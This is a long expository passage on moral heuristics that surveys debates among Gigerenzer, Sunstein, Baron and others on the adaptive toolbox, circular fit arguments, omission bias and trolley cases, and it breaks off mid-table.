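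In the earlier example, City A has a football team, while City B has a university and an airport. Suppose the validities of these cues are 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7. A standard measure of the evidence from a cue with validity v is ln(v/(1 − v)), which gives 1.39 for City A from football, and 1.10 and 0.85 for City B from the university and the airport. Someone who needs a lead of 1 will stop after football and choose City A, as take-the-best predicts. Someone who needs a lead of 3 will never reach it, so she will check all the cues and choose City B, which leads by 1.95 to 1.39. Both people use the same process with different thresholds, though they appear to use different strategies.

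Marewski pointed out in a 2010 comment on single-strategy models that the selection problem remains, because something must still set the threshold. The problem does become simpler, since one number can rise with the stakes and fall under time pressure. But this solution works less well for Gigerenzer's social rules. Changing the threshold can move a person between take-the-best and weighing all the cues, because these differ in how much evidence the person uses, but it can't turn dividing equally into keeping a default, because those rules are answers to different questions.

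Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a different single process, parallel constraint satisfaction. Cues and options form a network in which each cue supports some options and counts against others. Activation spreads back and forth until the network settles on the option that fits best with the rest of the network. In their experiments that displayed all the information at once, many people could combine several cues within a few seconds, which suggests that people can use a lot of information quickly.

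In Burger's experiment, the experimenter's instructions would support continuing, while the learner's groans and the peer's refusal would support stopping. This explains how some people could stop without a peer to copy, and why a peer's refusal might make only a small difference. The model also predicts that people will reinterpret the evidence to suit the choice they are moving toward. Those who continue should come to see the groans as less serious, which researchers could check by asking participants to rate the groans before and after the decision. But researchers must set a strength for every link in the network. If they do so after seeing the results, the model is as flexible as a toolbox of heuristics with no rule for choosing among them.

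Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jörg Rieskamp and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers showed in 2013 how to penalize a model for its flexibility. Their Bayesian method averages the model's predictions over all the settings allowed beforehand, instead of using only the setting that fits best.

Suppose a man faces ten conflicts between an authority and his peers, and sides with the authority in nine. In one model, he has only the authority heuristic, with a 10% chance of error each time. The probability of his exact series of choices is then 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. In a toolbox model, he has both heuristics, and his probability of using the authority heuristic can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely beforehand. The toolbox fits as well if that probability is 0.9, but averaged over all the values, the probability of his choices is 1/110, or about 0.009. The evidence favors the single heuristic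 by about four to one. If he had sided with the authority six times and with his peers four times, it would have favored the toolbox by about eight to one.

With this method, researchers can test a toolbox against its rivals, which critics had complained nobody could do. Scheibehenne and his colleagues applied it to judgment, children's thinking and other areas, and researchers could use it for moral choices too. But with a simple mixture like the one above, they can only estimate how often the man uses each heuristic. To predict when he will side with his peers, they must add a selection rule and test it too.

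### The difficulty of acquiring a good toolbox

Suppose people do have a selector that usually picks a suitable heuristic. Gigerenzer and his colleagues attribute this fit to evolution, learning and culture. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (2018), Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues studied how hard it would be for any such process to find a good toolbox of heuristics. Rich and colleagues extended their results.

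In one model, an environment is a set of situations, each defined by which events are present and which actions would be satisfactory. A toolbox contains a limited number of simple heuristics and a selector that chooses among them. Its score is the share of situations in which it produces a satisfactory action. With 40 events and ten actions, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ possible toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe.

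A search through a huge number of possibilities can still be easy, since a clever method may avoid checking most of them. But Otworowska and colleagues proved that finding a toolbox with a required minimum score is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method can reliably find one in every environment within a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

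The proof shows that anyone who could solve the toolbox problem quickly could also solve a problem already known to be hard. One version of that problem is to place a few fire stations so that every town either has one or borders a town that does. Choosing a few cues that together give the right response in every situation is a similar task.

Rich and colleagues found that the problem remains NP-hard even if a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist, if there are only two actions, or if the environment changes by just one event, situation or action at a time and the old toolbox was good. The result also holds if people acquire their heuristics from their culture, because it applies to any process of adaptation.

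These results are awkward for Gigerenzer because he and his colleagues have rejected rival models of the mind for being NP-hard. A heuristic is still easy to use, but a good set of heuristics may be hard to acquire. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich et al., 2020) argues that rival theories on which people make the best use of limited mental resources, such as Lieder and Griffiths's, also shift the hard part of the problem to evolution.

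The theorems do not show that people lack an adaptive toolbox, and Rich and colleagues call the hypothesis incomplete rather than false. The proofs concern methods that must work in every possible environment, but evolution and learning only had to work in the ones people lived in. Those environments may have had regularities that made a good toolbox easier to find. Gigerenzer's colleagues have studied which features of an environment allow a heuristic to succeed. They would also need to identify the features that allow people to find a good toolbox, because the search can be hard even when one exists.

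## Whether a heuristic's fit to its environment can be shown without circularity

To show that people have a good toolbox, researchers need a way to tell whether a heuristic suits the environment in which people use it. It is easy to argue in a circle here. Suppose a new employee copies her colleagues and does well, and a psychologist makes three claims:

1. Copying is adaptive in her office because it succeeded there.
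2. Her office is a suitable environment for copying because copying succeeded there.
3. Copying succeeded because it suits her office.

The third claim explains little, because the only evidence that copying suits the office is that it succeeded. If the employee had copied her colleagues and lost her job, the psychologist could just as easily have said that the office did not suit copying.

Explanations based on ecological rationality can be circular. *Ecological rationality and its contents* (Todd, Fiddick and Krauss, 2000) describes a two-way relationship between heuristics and environments. Researchers judge a heuristic's success by practical goals in a particular environment, and the heuristic succeeds because it fits the structure of that environment. This explanation is not circular if researchers can describe the structure without referring to the heuristic's success. Todd and colleagues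 say they can, because they can work out from a precisely defined heuristic which patterns of information it needs.

An explanation by fit avoids the circle if researchers do four things:

- They describe the environment without referring to how the heuristic did there.
- They choose the measure of success before they see the results.
- They name rival strategies and score them by the same measure. Otherwise an easy environment, where any strategy would work, looks like a good fit for this one.
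- They predict new cases, so that they can't tailor the description to the old ones.

In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) accept much of this. They evaluate strategies by a stated measure, such as profit or accuracy, and call for competitive tests on data not used to fit the strategies.

### Cue weights

Take-the-best can meet all four conditions. It always makes the same choice as a formula that adds up weighted yes-or-no cues if the weights halve at each step, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. With those weights, an option that has only the first cue beats an option that has the other three by 8 to 7. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first option would lose 6 to 4, but take-the-best would still choose it. Anyone can work this out before testing the heuristic, so describing the weights is not just another way of reporting the heuristic's success.

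In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek looked for weights like 8, 4, 2, 1 in 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology and sports. The weights for each comparison came from data that excluded the objects being compared. When all cues were yes-or-no, on average only 17% of the formulas had such weights, and 32 of the datasets had almost none. Yet in the median dataset, the first cue that differed pointed to the same object as the whole formula in 96% of comparisons.

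The weights 4, 3, 2, 1 help explain this. Two objects can differ on four yes-or-no cues in 40 ways, if we ignore which object comes first. The later cues outweigh the first cue that differs in only two of these and tie with it in three. Şimşek also found that in 87% of pairs, on average, one object never fell behind the other in a running count of cues taken in order of weight. In such pairs, the order of the weights alone determines which object the formula favors.

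A researcher who inferred from take-the-best's success that the weights must be like 8, 4, 2, 1 would have been wrong about most of these datasets. The heuristic suited them, but usually for a different reason, which became clear only because someone measured the weights separately.

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) point out in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment* that the researchers who reported the early successes of take-the-best showed little concern about whether their environments happened to favor it. James Shanteau and Rickey Thomas later built environments that they expected to be "friendly" or "unfriendly" to particular strategies, and simulations confirmed the effects. But the simulations did not establish how common each kind of environment is in daily life.

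Hogarth and Karelaia derived equations that predict the accuracy of five strategies from the statistical features of an environment. The strategies were a weighted sum, equal weights, take-the-best, a rule that waits for a second cue to confirm the first, and reliance on a single cue. These strategies disagreed in only 8 to 30% of the cases examined. A high success rate for one strategy is therefore weak evidence that it especially fits the environment, unless researchers also report how well the others did.

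### Copying the majority

Imitation can meet the same conditions when a question has an answer that researchers can check. Suppose a woman wants to know which of two charities spends more of its income on the people it helps, and she asks five friends. If each friend is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

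Suppose a person can copy either one of her five friends or the majority of them. If each friend is independently right 60% of the time, she will be right about 68% of the time by copying the majority, compared with 60% by copying one friend. If each is instead right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. She gains nothing by asking all five if at least three of them copied the same person, who is right 60% of the time, because those three always form a majority.

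Researchers can describe a person's environment by how accurately her friends answered earlier questions and whether they copied one another. They can then predict how well she would do on new questions by copying the majority, and compare that with copying one friend or relying on her own judgment. If she is right 75% of the time on her own, she should not copy the majority.

Imitation also changes the environment that imitators depend on. As more people copy their peers, fewer form independent opinions, and the majority opinion becomes less informative. Take-the-best does not have this difficulty, because the weights of cues stay the same however many people use it.

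The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a broader worry of this kind in 2003, arguing that simple heuristics seldom do well when other people compete and respond: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, answer him with a computer tournament by Leonidas Spiliopoulos and Ralph Hertwig. Ten strategies played one-off games against one another in 969 environments, which differed in how many actions each player had (2 to 20), how far the players' interests agreed, and how many of the payoffs were hidden (none to 80%).

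One simple strategy, called Level-1, treats all the opponent's actions as equally likely and picks the action with the highest average payoff. If one action yields 8, 1 or 3, depending on what the opponent does, and another always yields 5, Level-1 picks the second, because 5 is more than the first action's average of 4. Level-1 outperformed the textbook solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's, on three measures: average payoff against equally common opponents, payoff against the worst possible opponent, and average rank across all mixtures of opponents.

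The tournament compared strategies with named rivals in independently described environments, using several explicit measures, so it shows without circularity that a simple rule can do well in competition. But the games were one-off, so nobody could learn an opponent's habits and exploit them, and no strategy had to detect a lie. Sterelny's worry remains for longer relationships. The measures were also based on the player's own payoffs, so they can't show whether a strategy was fair or kind.

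Hertwig and colleagues concede that a list of favorable environments is not enough to predict where a heuristic will fail, so they want theories of how environments get their structure. One of their examples is a heuristic for estimating the chance of winning a prize from its size. If a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $98, a person estimates her chance as 2/(2 + 98), or 2%. This works where people compete for limited prizes, because larger prizes attract more competitors. This explanation predicts that the heuristic will do badly in a newly formed market, or when there is enough of something for everyone. Gigerenzer's essay on morals has no comparable theory of when imitation or equal division will fail.

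### A measure of moral success

Unlike the question about the charities, the question of whether to give to charity has no answer that researchers can look up. They must therefore define success before they can call a heuristic successful in moral life. Hertwig and colleagues mention health, wealth, happiness in marriage, accuracy and speed as possible measures, and recommend using more than one to see whether the results agree. This is good advice if researchers also report the measures on which the heuristic did badly.

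Bruni, Mameli and Rini (2014), in *The science of morality and its normative implications*, argue that Gigerenzer faces a dilemma. They take him to advise people to rely on heuristics instead of conscious deliberation with a lot of information. This advice assumes that heuristics lead to better results, by either a moral or a nonmoral standard. If the standard is moral, it needs a justification that the heuristics can't supply, because the same heuristic leads to good conduct in one environment and bad conduct in another. If the standard is nonmoral, such as peace or stable cooperation, the advice requires evidence that heuristics achieve it better than the alternatives across many contexts. They find no such evidence in his work and think it would be hard to collect.

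The moral half of the dilemma is a stronger objection to the advice than to the descriptive theory. Researchers can use a moral measure in a test without justifying it. For example, if parents want to give each child the same total attention, researchers can count the middle child's smaller share as a failure of equal division. Someone who thinks that parents should favor the neediest child can accept this result. Gigerenzer himself says that these parents miss their goal, so he does not count every outcome of a heuristic as a success. But the result doesn't show whether equal attention is the right goal for parents.

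The nonmoral half of the objection is correct that evidence is missing, but researchers could start to gather it. They could study housing cooperatives that share a heating bill, some by splitting it equally and others by charging for use. They would first measure how much use varies among the households in each cooperative, then predict that equal splitting will cause fewer disputes where use is similar and more where it varies widely. Counting disputes over the next year would test the prediction.

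Bruni and colleagues doubt that heuristics would always do best in such comparisons. Some shared goals seem to require slow negotiation. Officials who choose the default for organ donation have to study how citizens respond to defaults, even if citizens then keep the chosen one without thinking. Evidence that a heuristic works well for citizens would therefore not show that officials should rely on one too.

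Gigerenzer answers the question about standards by saying that people supply their own goals. This is a fair way to measure success if researchers identify those goals independently of people's behavior. If they infer the goals from the behavior, anyone who keeps a default counts as having wanted it, so the default heuristic can never fail.

Surveys are one way to find out people's goals, but they also show that goals conflict. If the Swedish survey on organ donation is representative, at least five people in 100 were potential donors without having said they were willing. Gigerenzer says that setting a default is not paternalistic as long as it helps people reach their own goals and does not force them. In Schönau, the default helped supporters of green electricity reach their goals, but it also led many people who had opposed green electricity to go along with it. Calling the default a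 success overall requires weighing the two groups' goals against each other, and an appeal to people's own goals gives no way to do that.

### Group coherence as the function of morality

A more general measure would be how well a heuristic holds a group together. Gigerenzer takes from Darwin the idea that morality originally served to coordinate groups. Darwin thought that a tribe would defeat most others if many of its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good. Gigerenzer qualifies Darwin's assumption with an "if" and allows that coordination may not be the only function of morality in modern societies.

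Even if Darwin was right, coherence is a poor measure of moral success because it can serve a bad end. Gigerenzer notes that terrorists, the Mafia and drug gangs follow moral principles too. If gang members keep quiet about a murder because their peers do, imitation helps hold the gang together at the expense of its victims.

The sociologist Steve Fuller raised a related objection before Gigerenzer wrote his essay on morals. In *Against an uncritical sense of adaptiveness* (2001), Fuller argued that the adaptive toolbox left no place for questioning the environments in which people decide, so one could use it to justify all sorts of conformity as rational. Gigerenzer partly answers him in the essay, since he wants to redesign environments and asks what a virtuous environment for humans would be. But coherence can't be the standard for choosing one, because a close-knit gang would also meet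 it.

The theory's appeal to coordination is also circular. Gigerenzer proposes imitation and the default heuristic as good candidates for the toolbox because they can make groups more coherent. Since he chose them for this reason, he can't then use their effect on groups as evidence that morality is for coordination. Members of a group can also behave alike without the group holding together. If housemates copy the majority and the majority stops washing up, they will all behave alike but may soon move out. To test whether imitation holds groups together, researchers would need a separate measure of coherence, such as how many members leave.

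The claim about evolution is weak for a different reason, because it is largely untested. People might have come to imitate one another for another reason. Gigerenzer himself notes that imitation lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned, which would be useful even if it did nothing for group unity. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need evidence about the past, such as whether groups with more imitation lasted longer.

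Researchers can test whether a heuristic suits a present environment without settling its evolutionary history. Todd and colleagues separate the two questions, noting that take-the-best can suit comparisons of German cities even though no such comparisons shaped human evolution. They add that take-the-best exploits a steep fall in importance from one cue to the next, and that this pattern has most likely been a lasting feature of the world. This is a guess about the past, and Şimşek found that cue weights fall steeply enough in only a minority of modern cases.

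An evolutionary explanation can also mislead about who benefits. Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014), in *Can evolution get us off the hook?*, use the term "locus shift" for crediting a person with rationality because evolution designed her mind well. A bee that dies when it stings may help spread the genes it shares with its hive, but the bee gains nothing. In Darwin's account, a tribe may also win because some of its members die for it.

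Boudry and colleagues add that people can keep using a heuristic after the conditions that made it useful are gone. Recognizing a name may once have been a reliable sign of value, but companies can now pay to make a brand familiar without improving the product. Copying peers may likewise have helped people who lived in small bands, but it may be a bad rule for a teenager whose friends drink and drive.

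## Moral heuristics as errors or as adaptive rules

People who keep using a rule after the reason for it no longer applies will make mistakes. Sunstein and the psychologist Jonathan Baron think this happens often in moral judgment, and that the mistakes end up in law and public policy. Gigerenzer agrees that heuristics can go badly wrong. But it is unclear how anyone could tell that a moral judgment is a mistake.

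### Attribute substitution

In 2002 Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick proposed that heuristics work by attribute substitution. When a person finds it hard to judge one thing (the target attribute), she judges something easier (the heuristic attribute) and gives that answer instead, usually without noticing. If she doesn't know whether more people die by suicide or homicide, she may go by which kind of death comes to mind more easily.

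Researchers can test whether people judge a target attribute by substituting a heuristic one. If people do, they should give the same answer in two cases that match on the heuristic attribute, even if the target attribute differs. For causes of death, researchers can also look up the actual frequencies and measure how far off people's estimates are.

In 2005 Sunstein applied the idea to moral judgment, where the target is what morality or the law requires. He says that many American law students, when unsure about a constitutional question, ask what Justice Antonin Scalia thinks and then agree or do the opposite. More often, in his view, people take a rule that is sound in most cases and apply it where the reason for it is absent. "People should not be permitted to engage in moral wrongdoing for a fee" is a good rule about assault, but he thinks people who oppose tradable pollution permits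 misapply it, because some pollution is a by-product of things worth having.

Sunstein's moral heuristics are much narrower than representativeness or availability. The legal scholar Rachlinski (2008), in *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, counts this in their favor. Kahneman and Tversky had written as if everyone used the same few processes, yet some people get the Linda problem right. Rules tied to particular problems can accommodate such differences. But a theory that adds a new rule for each new finding is ad hoc. Critics see this fault in Gigerenzer's toolbox, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock made the same complaint about Sunstein's list. Sunstein himself granted that some of his heuristics were open to the charge.

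### Airbags and punitive damages

Sunstein's catalogue covers risk, punishment, reproduction and "playing God", and the difference between acts and omissions. In one of his best examples, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two thirds chose the first car. People had not misunderstood the numbers, because they took the smaller risk when the choice was only between 2% and 1.01%.

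Sunstein attributes betrayal aversion to the rule "punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust". The rule makes sense for a babysitter who steals but not for an airbag, which can't betray anyone. Koehler and Gershoff, whose result he was explaining, thought a safety device that kills does further harm by destroying people's trust in carmakers and regulators, so it may be reasonable to give something up to avoid it. Sunstein answered that this harm arises only because people are averse to betrayal, so it can't justify the aversion.

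His answer is too quick, since distress is bad for people even when it is unreasonable. The death rates are a stronger argument for his view. In 10,000 serious crashes, 200 drivers of the first car would die, compared with 101 drivers of the second, including one killed by the airbag. To justify choosing the first car, the broken trust from that one death would have to be as bad as 99 more deaths.

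The other example concerns damages. Suppose a company's dumping does $1 million of harm, and such companies are caught one time in four. If a company pays only for the harm when it is caught, dumping costs it $250,000 on average. To make the average cost equal the harm, a court would have to divide the harm by the probability of detection and award $4 million. Sunstein, David Schkade and Kahneman described the same wrongdoing to different people and varied the probability of detection, but the awards did not change. In a second experiment, strong majorities rejected decisions to raise or lower penalties according to the probability of detection.

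Sunstein infers that people use an outrage heuristic, setting the penalty by how outraged they feel. The result fits attribute substitution, because the outrage stayed the same while the case for deterrence varied. But a retributivist, who thinks punishment should depend only on what the wrongdoer did, would respond the same way and deny having made a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson offered another defense, arguing that jurors know their job is to judge one defendant and that legislatures are better placed to work out what deters companies.

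Sunstein wanted to show error without assuming a controversial moral theory, so he relied on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of a law matter, other things being equal. Violations of rights can count among the consequences, so one need not be a utilitarian to accept it. The legal scholar Matthew Adler replied that this view is too weak to show error. A retributivist can agree that consequences count for something and still set damages by what the wrongdoer deserves. To call jurors who do the same mistaken, Sunstein must say that consequences can outweigh desert, which is controversial. Sunstein conceded that many of his examples fail on the weaker reading, but he expected most people to agree on reflection that their intuitions were mistaken.

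### Omission bias

Baron is a utilitarian and thinks Sunstein should be bolder. His best-known experiments concern omission bias, the tendency to judge harm done by acting more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In 1990 Ilana Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate a child. Someone who cares only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Many set the limit well below that, averaging about 5. People also showed the bias when they imagined making policy for many children.

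Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron tried to hold both intention and outcome constant. In one of their stories, a tennis player named John plans to recommend a salad dressing that will make his opponent ill. In one ending, he recommends it. In the other, the opponent orders it before John can speak, and John says nothing. About a third of participants thought John behaved worse when he made the recommendation.

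Baron's explanation is that people overgeneralize. Those who do harm by acting usually have worse intentions than those who let it happen, and the harm is usually more certain. People learn to condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions, and they keep doing so when these differences are absent.

The tennis story is better evidence for this than the vaccine case, because vaccinating also means changing the status quo, interfering with nature and causing harm directly. The psychologist Christopher Anderson warned that these factors are hard to separate outside the laboratory, and that people in some experiments favor action instead. Most participants in the tennis story did not show the bias, since they saw no difference between action and inaction.

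The vaccine result can also be described without calling it a bias. Someone who thinks that causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one would set a limit of 5. That weighting is easier to defend for an official, who would be killing some children to save others, than for a parent. The parent's child faces both risks and gains nothing from a choice that makes death more likely.

### What Gigerenzer and Sunstein each assert

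Gigerenzer and Sunstein debated the issue in a 2008 volume edited by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. Gigerenzer's chapter discusses Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit ordered in 1942 to massacre the Jews of Józefów, in Poland. Its commander allowed men who did not feel up to it to step out, but only about a dozen of some 500 did so at once. Gigerenzer suggests that the others followed the rule "don't break ranks", so he doesn't think that heuristics always lead to good conduct.

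In his reply, Sunstein argued that moral heuristics exist and that they lead to moral errors. He also granted that it is contentious to treat moral problems as problems of arithmetic. In 2005 he had already allowed that people might do worse without their simple moral rules than with them. The two therefore agree that heuristics often work and sometimes fail. Their differences are these:

| | Sunstein | Gigerenzer |
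|---|---|---|
| Typical heuristic | a moral rule, such as "do not tamper with nature" | a social rule that people also use outside morals, such as copying peers |
| Why it fails | people apply it where its rationale is absent | the environment does not suit it |
| Standard of comparison | what morality requires, on modest assumptions | how rival strategies do by a stated measure |
| Main remedy | reflect, and don't let the intuition dictate the law | change the environment |

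Gigerenzer had objected to consequentialism because nobody can calculate which action will have the best consequences. The philosophers Julia Driver and Don Loeb replied that consequentialists usually offer a standard for what makes an action right, not a procedure for deciding what to do. A consequentialist can therefore tell people to follow simple rules if doing so leads to better results than trying to calculate.

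This answers the charge that consequentialism asks the impossible of people, but it doesn't remove Gigerenzer's underlying worry, which he maintained in his reply, that the best action in a large world is unknowable. If he is right, nobody can count how often a heuristic misses it. But critics can often compare two rules without knowing the best action. We can be sure, for example, that "don't break ranks" led to a worse result at Józefów than refusing to shoot would have.

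### Whether there is a target to miss

Kahneman and Tversky could show that people were wrong about how many words end in "-ing" by counting the words. Critics of Sunstein argue that nothing comparable is possible in morals:

1. To show that a heuristic led to an error, researchers must know the right answer independently of the heuristic.
2. For the size of a city, they can look it up.
3. For the wrongness of an act, they need a moral theory.
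4. Moral theories disagree, and what is a shortcut according to one may be the target according to another.
5. So researchers can't establish moral errors, or even say which rules are heuristics, without taking sides in ethics.

The psychologists Michael Waldmann, Jonas Nagel and Alex Wiegmann made this objection. Sinnott-Armstrong, Liane Young and Fiery Cushman recognize it too, though they are sympathetic to the idea that moral intuitions work by attribute substitution.

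The rule "never knowingly cause a death" illustrates premise 4. A utilitarian may regard it as a shortcut for keeping deaths low, while a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, may regard it as part of what morality requires. The deontologist can also say that adding up welfare is the shortcut, since it usually picks out the right act but sometimes recommends a terrible one. Sunstein acknowledged that his opponents could make this argument.

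The legal scholar Barbara Fried gave a harder case. The public will spend millions to rescue a child who has fallen down a well, yet refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save 100 lives. Many people think it is dehumanizing to stand by while someone who could be rescued dies. They may hold this as a principle in its own right, although one could also say that they are using sympathy as a poor guide to saving lives.

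Rachlinski reads Sunstein as saying that building a moral theory on intuitions is as misguided as building mathematics on them. The comparison is weakest on the point most important to Sunstein's argument, which is how to correct a mistaken intuition. Mathematicians can use a proof, but moral philosophers who reject one intuition usually rely on another.

Premise 1 is too strong, however, because researchers can sometimes find an error without knowing the right answer. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. Most people preferred a program that would save 200 for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most preferred the gamble. The options are the same under both descriptions, so the two majorities can't both have had good reason for their choice.

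Sunstein proposed a similar test for the rule against knowingly causing death. One company knows its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, and another knows its product exposes each of ten million customers to a one-in-a-million risk of death. He predicted, without collecting data, that people would punish the first more severely. The second company also kills ten people on average, and if the risks are independent, the chance that it kills nobody is about 1 in 22,000. Someone who condemned only the first would have to explain why that tiny chance matters. Tests like this expose inconsistency, but many of Sunstein's other examples, including the punitive damages, involve none.

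### Errors by a person's own standards

The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann suggested that researchers count a judgment as an error only if the person would reject it on reflection. In one study by Pizarro and his colleagues, participants blamed a murderer less if he tripped while attacking his victim and stabbed him by accident than if the stabbing went as planned. When the researchers asked for the most rational response, participants blamed him equally in both cases, so their first judgment was a mistake by their own standards.

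By this test, the same judgment can be an error for one person and not for another. Tetlock and colleagues asked managers about an employee who failed to mail a package on time. Both liberals and conservatives were harsher when the consequences happened to be severe. Liberals reduced the punishment after considering what they would have done if the consequences had been mild, but conservatives thought it right to take the outcome into account.

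Herman (2019), in *Subjective Moral Biases & Fallacies*, develops this approach at length, measuring error by an idealized version of the person's own morality. By this standard, a committed opponent of racism who unconsciously discriminates makes an error, but a man who sincerely believes in racial dominance does not, at least if idealizing his morality leaves that belief in place. Herman chooses this standard partly because he wants to explain flawed moral reasoning, and he treats a wrong moral view as a different cause of immoral acts. He also chooses it because people are more likely to correct a judgment that conflicts with a standard they already accept.

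Reflection is an imperfect test because people may use it to defend what they already feel. Jonathan Haidt interviewed several hundred people about taboo violations such as safe, consensual sex between adult siblings, and never saw anyone realize that the usual objection didn't apply and change their mind. Sunstein objected that the more stubborn an intuition is, the less likely reflection is to expose it. He could also cite Baron and Leshner's evidence that people treat supposedly absolute values as less absolute once they consider the tradeoffs. Researchers would need to say in advance how much information and argument a person must consider before her answer counts.

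Herman also questions whether "heuristic" is a useful category for explaining how people think. In the tradition of Kahneman and Tversky, a heuristic is a shortcut compared with what an ideally rational person would do. Herman argues that this contrast plays no part in causing a person's judgment. If philosophers proved that harmful omissions are less bad than harmful acts, Baron's participants would no longer be taking a flawed shortcut, but nothing in their minds would have changed. Herman therefore replaces "moral heuristic" with "subjective moral fallacy", a term for explaining why someone reached a judgment other than the one her own morality supports.

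He is right that calling a process a shortcut doesn't explain how it works. But "jurors set damages by how outraged they feel" is a causal claim, and would still be one if retributivists were right. His argument applies even less to Gigerenzer's rules. Take-the-best specifies where search stops, and researchers can check whether people stop there without knowing what an ideally rational person would do.

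### When calculation is unreliable

Baron's practical advice also assumes that people who try to bring about the best consequences will come closer to doing so. He admits that this may be false in personal life, but thinks it roughly true for public policy. The psychologists Bennis, Medin and Bartels, in *Perspectives on the Ecology of Decision Modes* (2010), are more doubtful. They argue that cost-benefit analysis looks better in experiments than it should, because experimenters make closed-world assumptions, deciding which facts are relevant and treating participants who consider anything else as irrational.

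Suppose a doctor could prevent 10 units of harm by breaking a patient's confidence, which would do the patient 4 units of harm. On these figures she should tell. But if word gets out, five other patients will hide their symptoms and suffer 2 units of harm each, so telling produces a net loss of 4 units instead of a gain of 6. A doctor who always keeps confidences avoids this loss without having to foresee it, but she also forgoes the gain when word would not have got out. Her rule does better on average if the probability that word gets out is above 60%, because at 60% the expected extra harm (0.6 × 10) equals the gain of 6.

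Bennis and colleagues think that rules can reflect such hidden costs because natural selection, culture and personal experience have shaped the rules. They compare an incomplete cost-benefit analysis to a sample from a population, which is useful only if it is unbiased, and they cite many studies in which people's estimates of costs and benefits were biased.

Max Bazerman and Joshua Greene replied that analysts can include fairness, precedent and even moral rules among the costs and benefits, and that they should respond to biased estimates by improving them. They saw no evidence that following moral rules generally leads to better outcomes than careful analysis. Bennis and colleagues answered that there is also no evidence that careful analysis generally leads to better outcomes. They added that if analysts bring in fairness or precedent only after seeing what people chose, they can explain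 any choice. This objection is fair when the aim is to explain behavior, but it doesn't apply to an analyst who lists these considerations beforehand to reach a decision.

Both sides also cited evidence from patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, who are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Bazerman and Greene took this as a sign that emotion leads other people away from what they really prefer. Bennis and colleagues noted that such patients often make disastrous decisions in their own lives. Neither inference is strong, because the damage affects much more than how people weigh costs and benefits.

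Barry Schwartz thought that neither rules nor calculation was enough to explain how people decide, as did Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell. Bennis and colleagues agreed, and said they had stressed the merits of rules only to correct an imbalance in the research. Like Gigerenzer, they want to know which way of deciding works in which setting.

### Questions for experiments and questions for ethics

Experiments can show whether people who refuse the vaccine are responding to the difference between acting and not acting, or to what is natural or familiar. They can also show whether these people would still refuse after comparing the expected deaths with and without the vaccine. Health records could show whether parents who follow a simple rule, such as doing what their doctor recommends, lose fewer children than parents who try to weigh the risks themselves.

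If the vaccine kills 7 children in 10,000 and the flu kills 10, simple arithmetic shows that refusing the vaccine leads to three more deaths per 10,000. But no experiment can settle whether seven deaths caused by a vaccination program are worse than ten deaths from flu. Sunstein and Baron must answer that question before they can call an official's refusal a moral error. Gigerenzer can explain the refusal by a heuristic without answering it, but he would need an answer to claim that the heuristic had served the official well.

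## Moral judgments that depend on the structure of an act

The vaccine and salad dressing experiments tested whether people distinguish acting from doing nothing. People also distinguish between two harmful acts that save the same number of lives. Philosophers and psychologists study these judgments with trolley cases, which Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed.

In the switch case, a runaway train is heading for five people. Denise, a passenger, can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, Frank stands above the tracks next to a heavy man and can save the five only by shoving the man in front of the train. Most people think Denise may turn the train but Frank may not push the man.

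Several simple rules would explain this difference, such as "don't kill with your own hands" or "don't use a person as a means". Loop cases help tell these rules apart. Ned can turn the train onto a side track that rejoins the main one before it reaches the five. A heavy man is standing on the side track, and his body will stop the train. Oscar faces the same choice, except that a heavy object will stop the train and a man happens to be standing in front of it. Ned and Oscar both throw a switch, but only Ned needs the man's body to stop the train.

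Critics can use such cases to argue against explaining moral judgment by simple heuristics:

1. A one-cue rule gives the same verdict on any two cases that match on its cue.
2. For each cue that seems to explain people's judgments, there are cases that match on it but that people judge differently.
3. So no one-cue rule explains these judgments.
4. People must instead work out how an act, its effects and the person's intentions are related.
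5. Working this out takes more than a fast-and-frugal heuristic allows.

### Personal force and using someone as a means

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, presented these four cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website. They asked whether the act was morally permissible, and analyzed only the first case each person judged.

Joshua Greene and colleagues published more variations in 2009. They defined personal force as force that comes from the person's own muscles, as in a push. In one variation, a man uses a switch to drop the victim through a trapdoor into the train's path. In another, he runs along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will divert the train, knowing he will knock a worker to his death on the way.

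| Case | Personal force | Victim used as a means | Share who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise turns the train | no | no | 89% |
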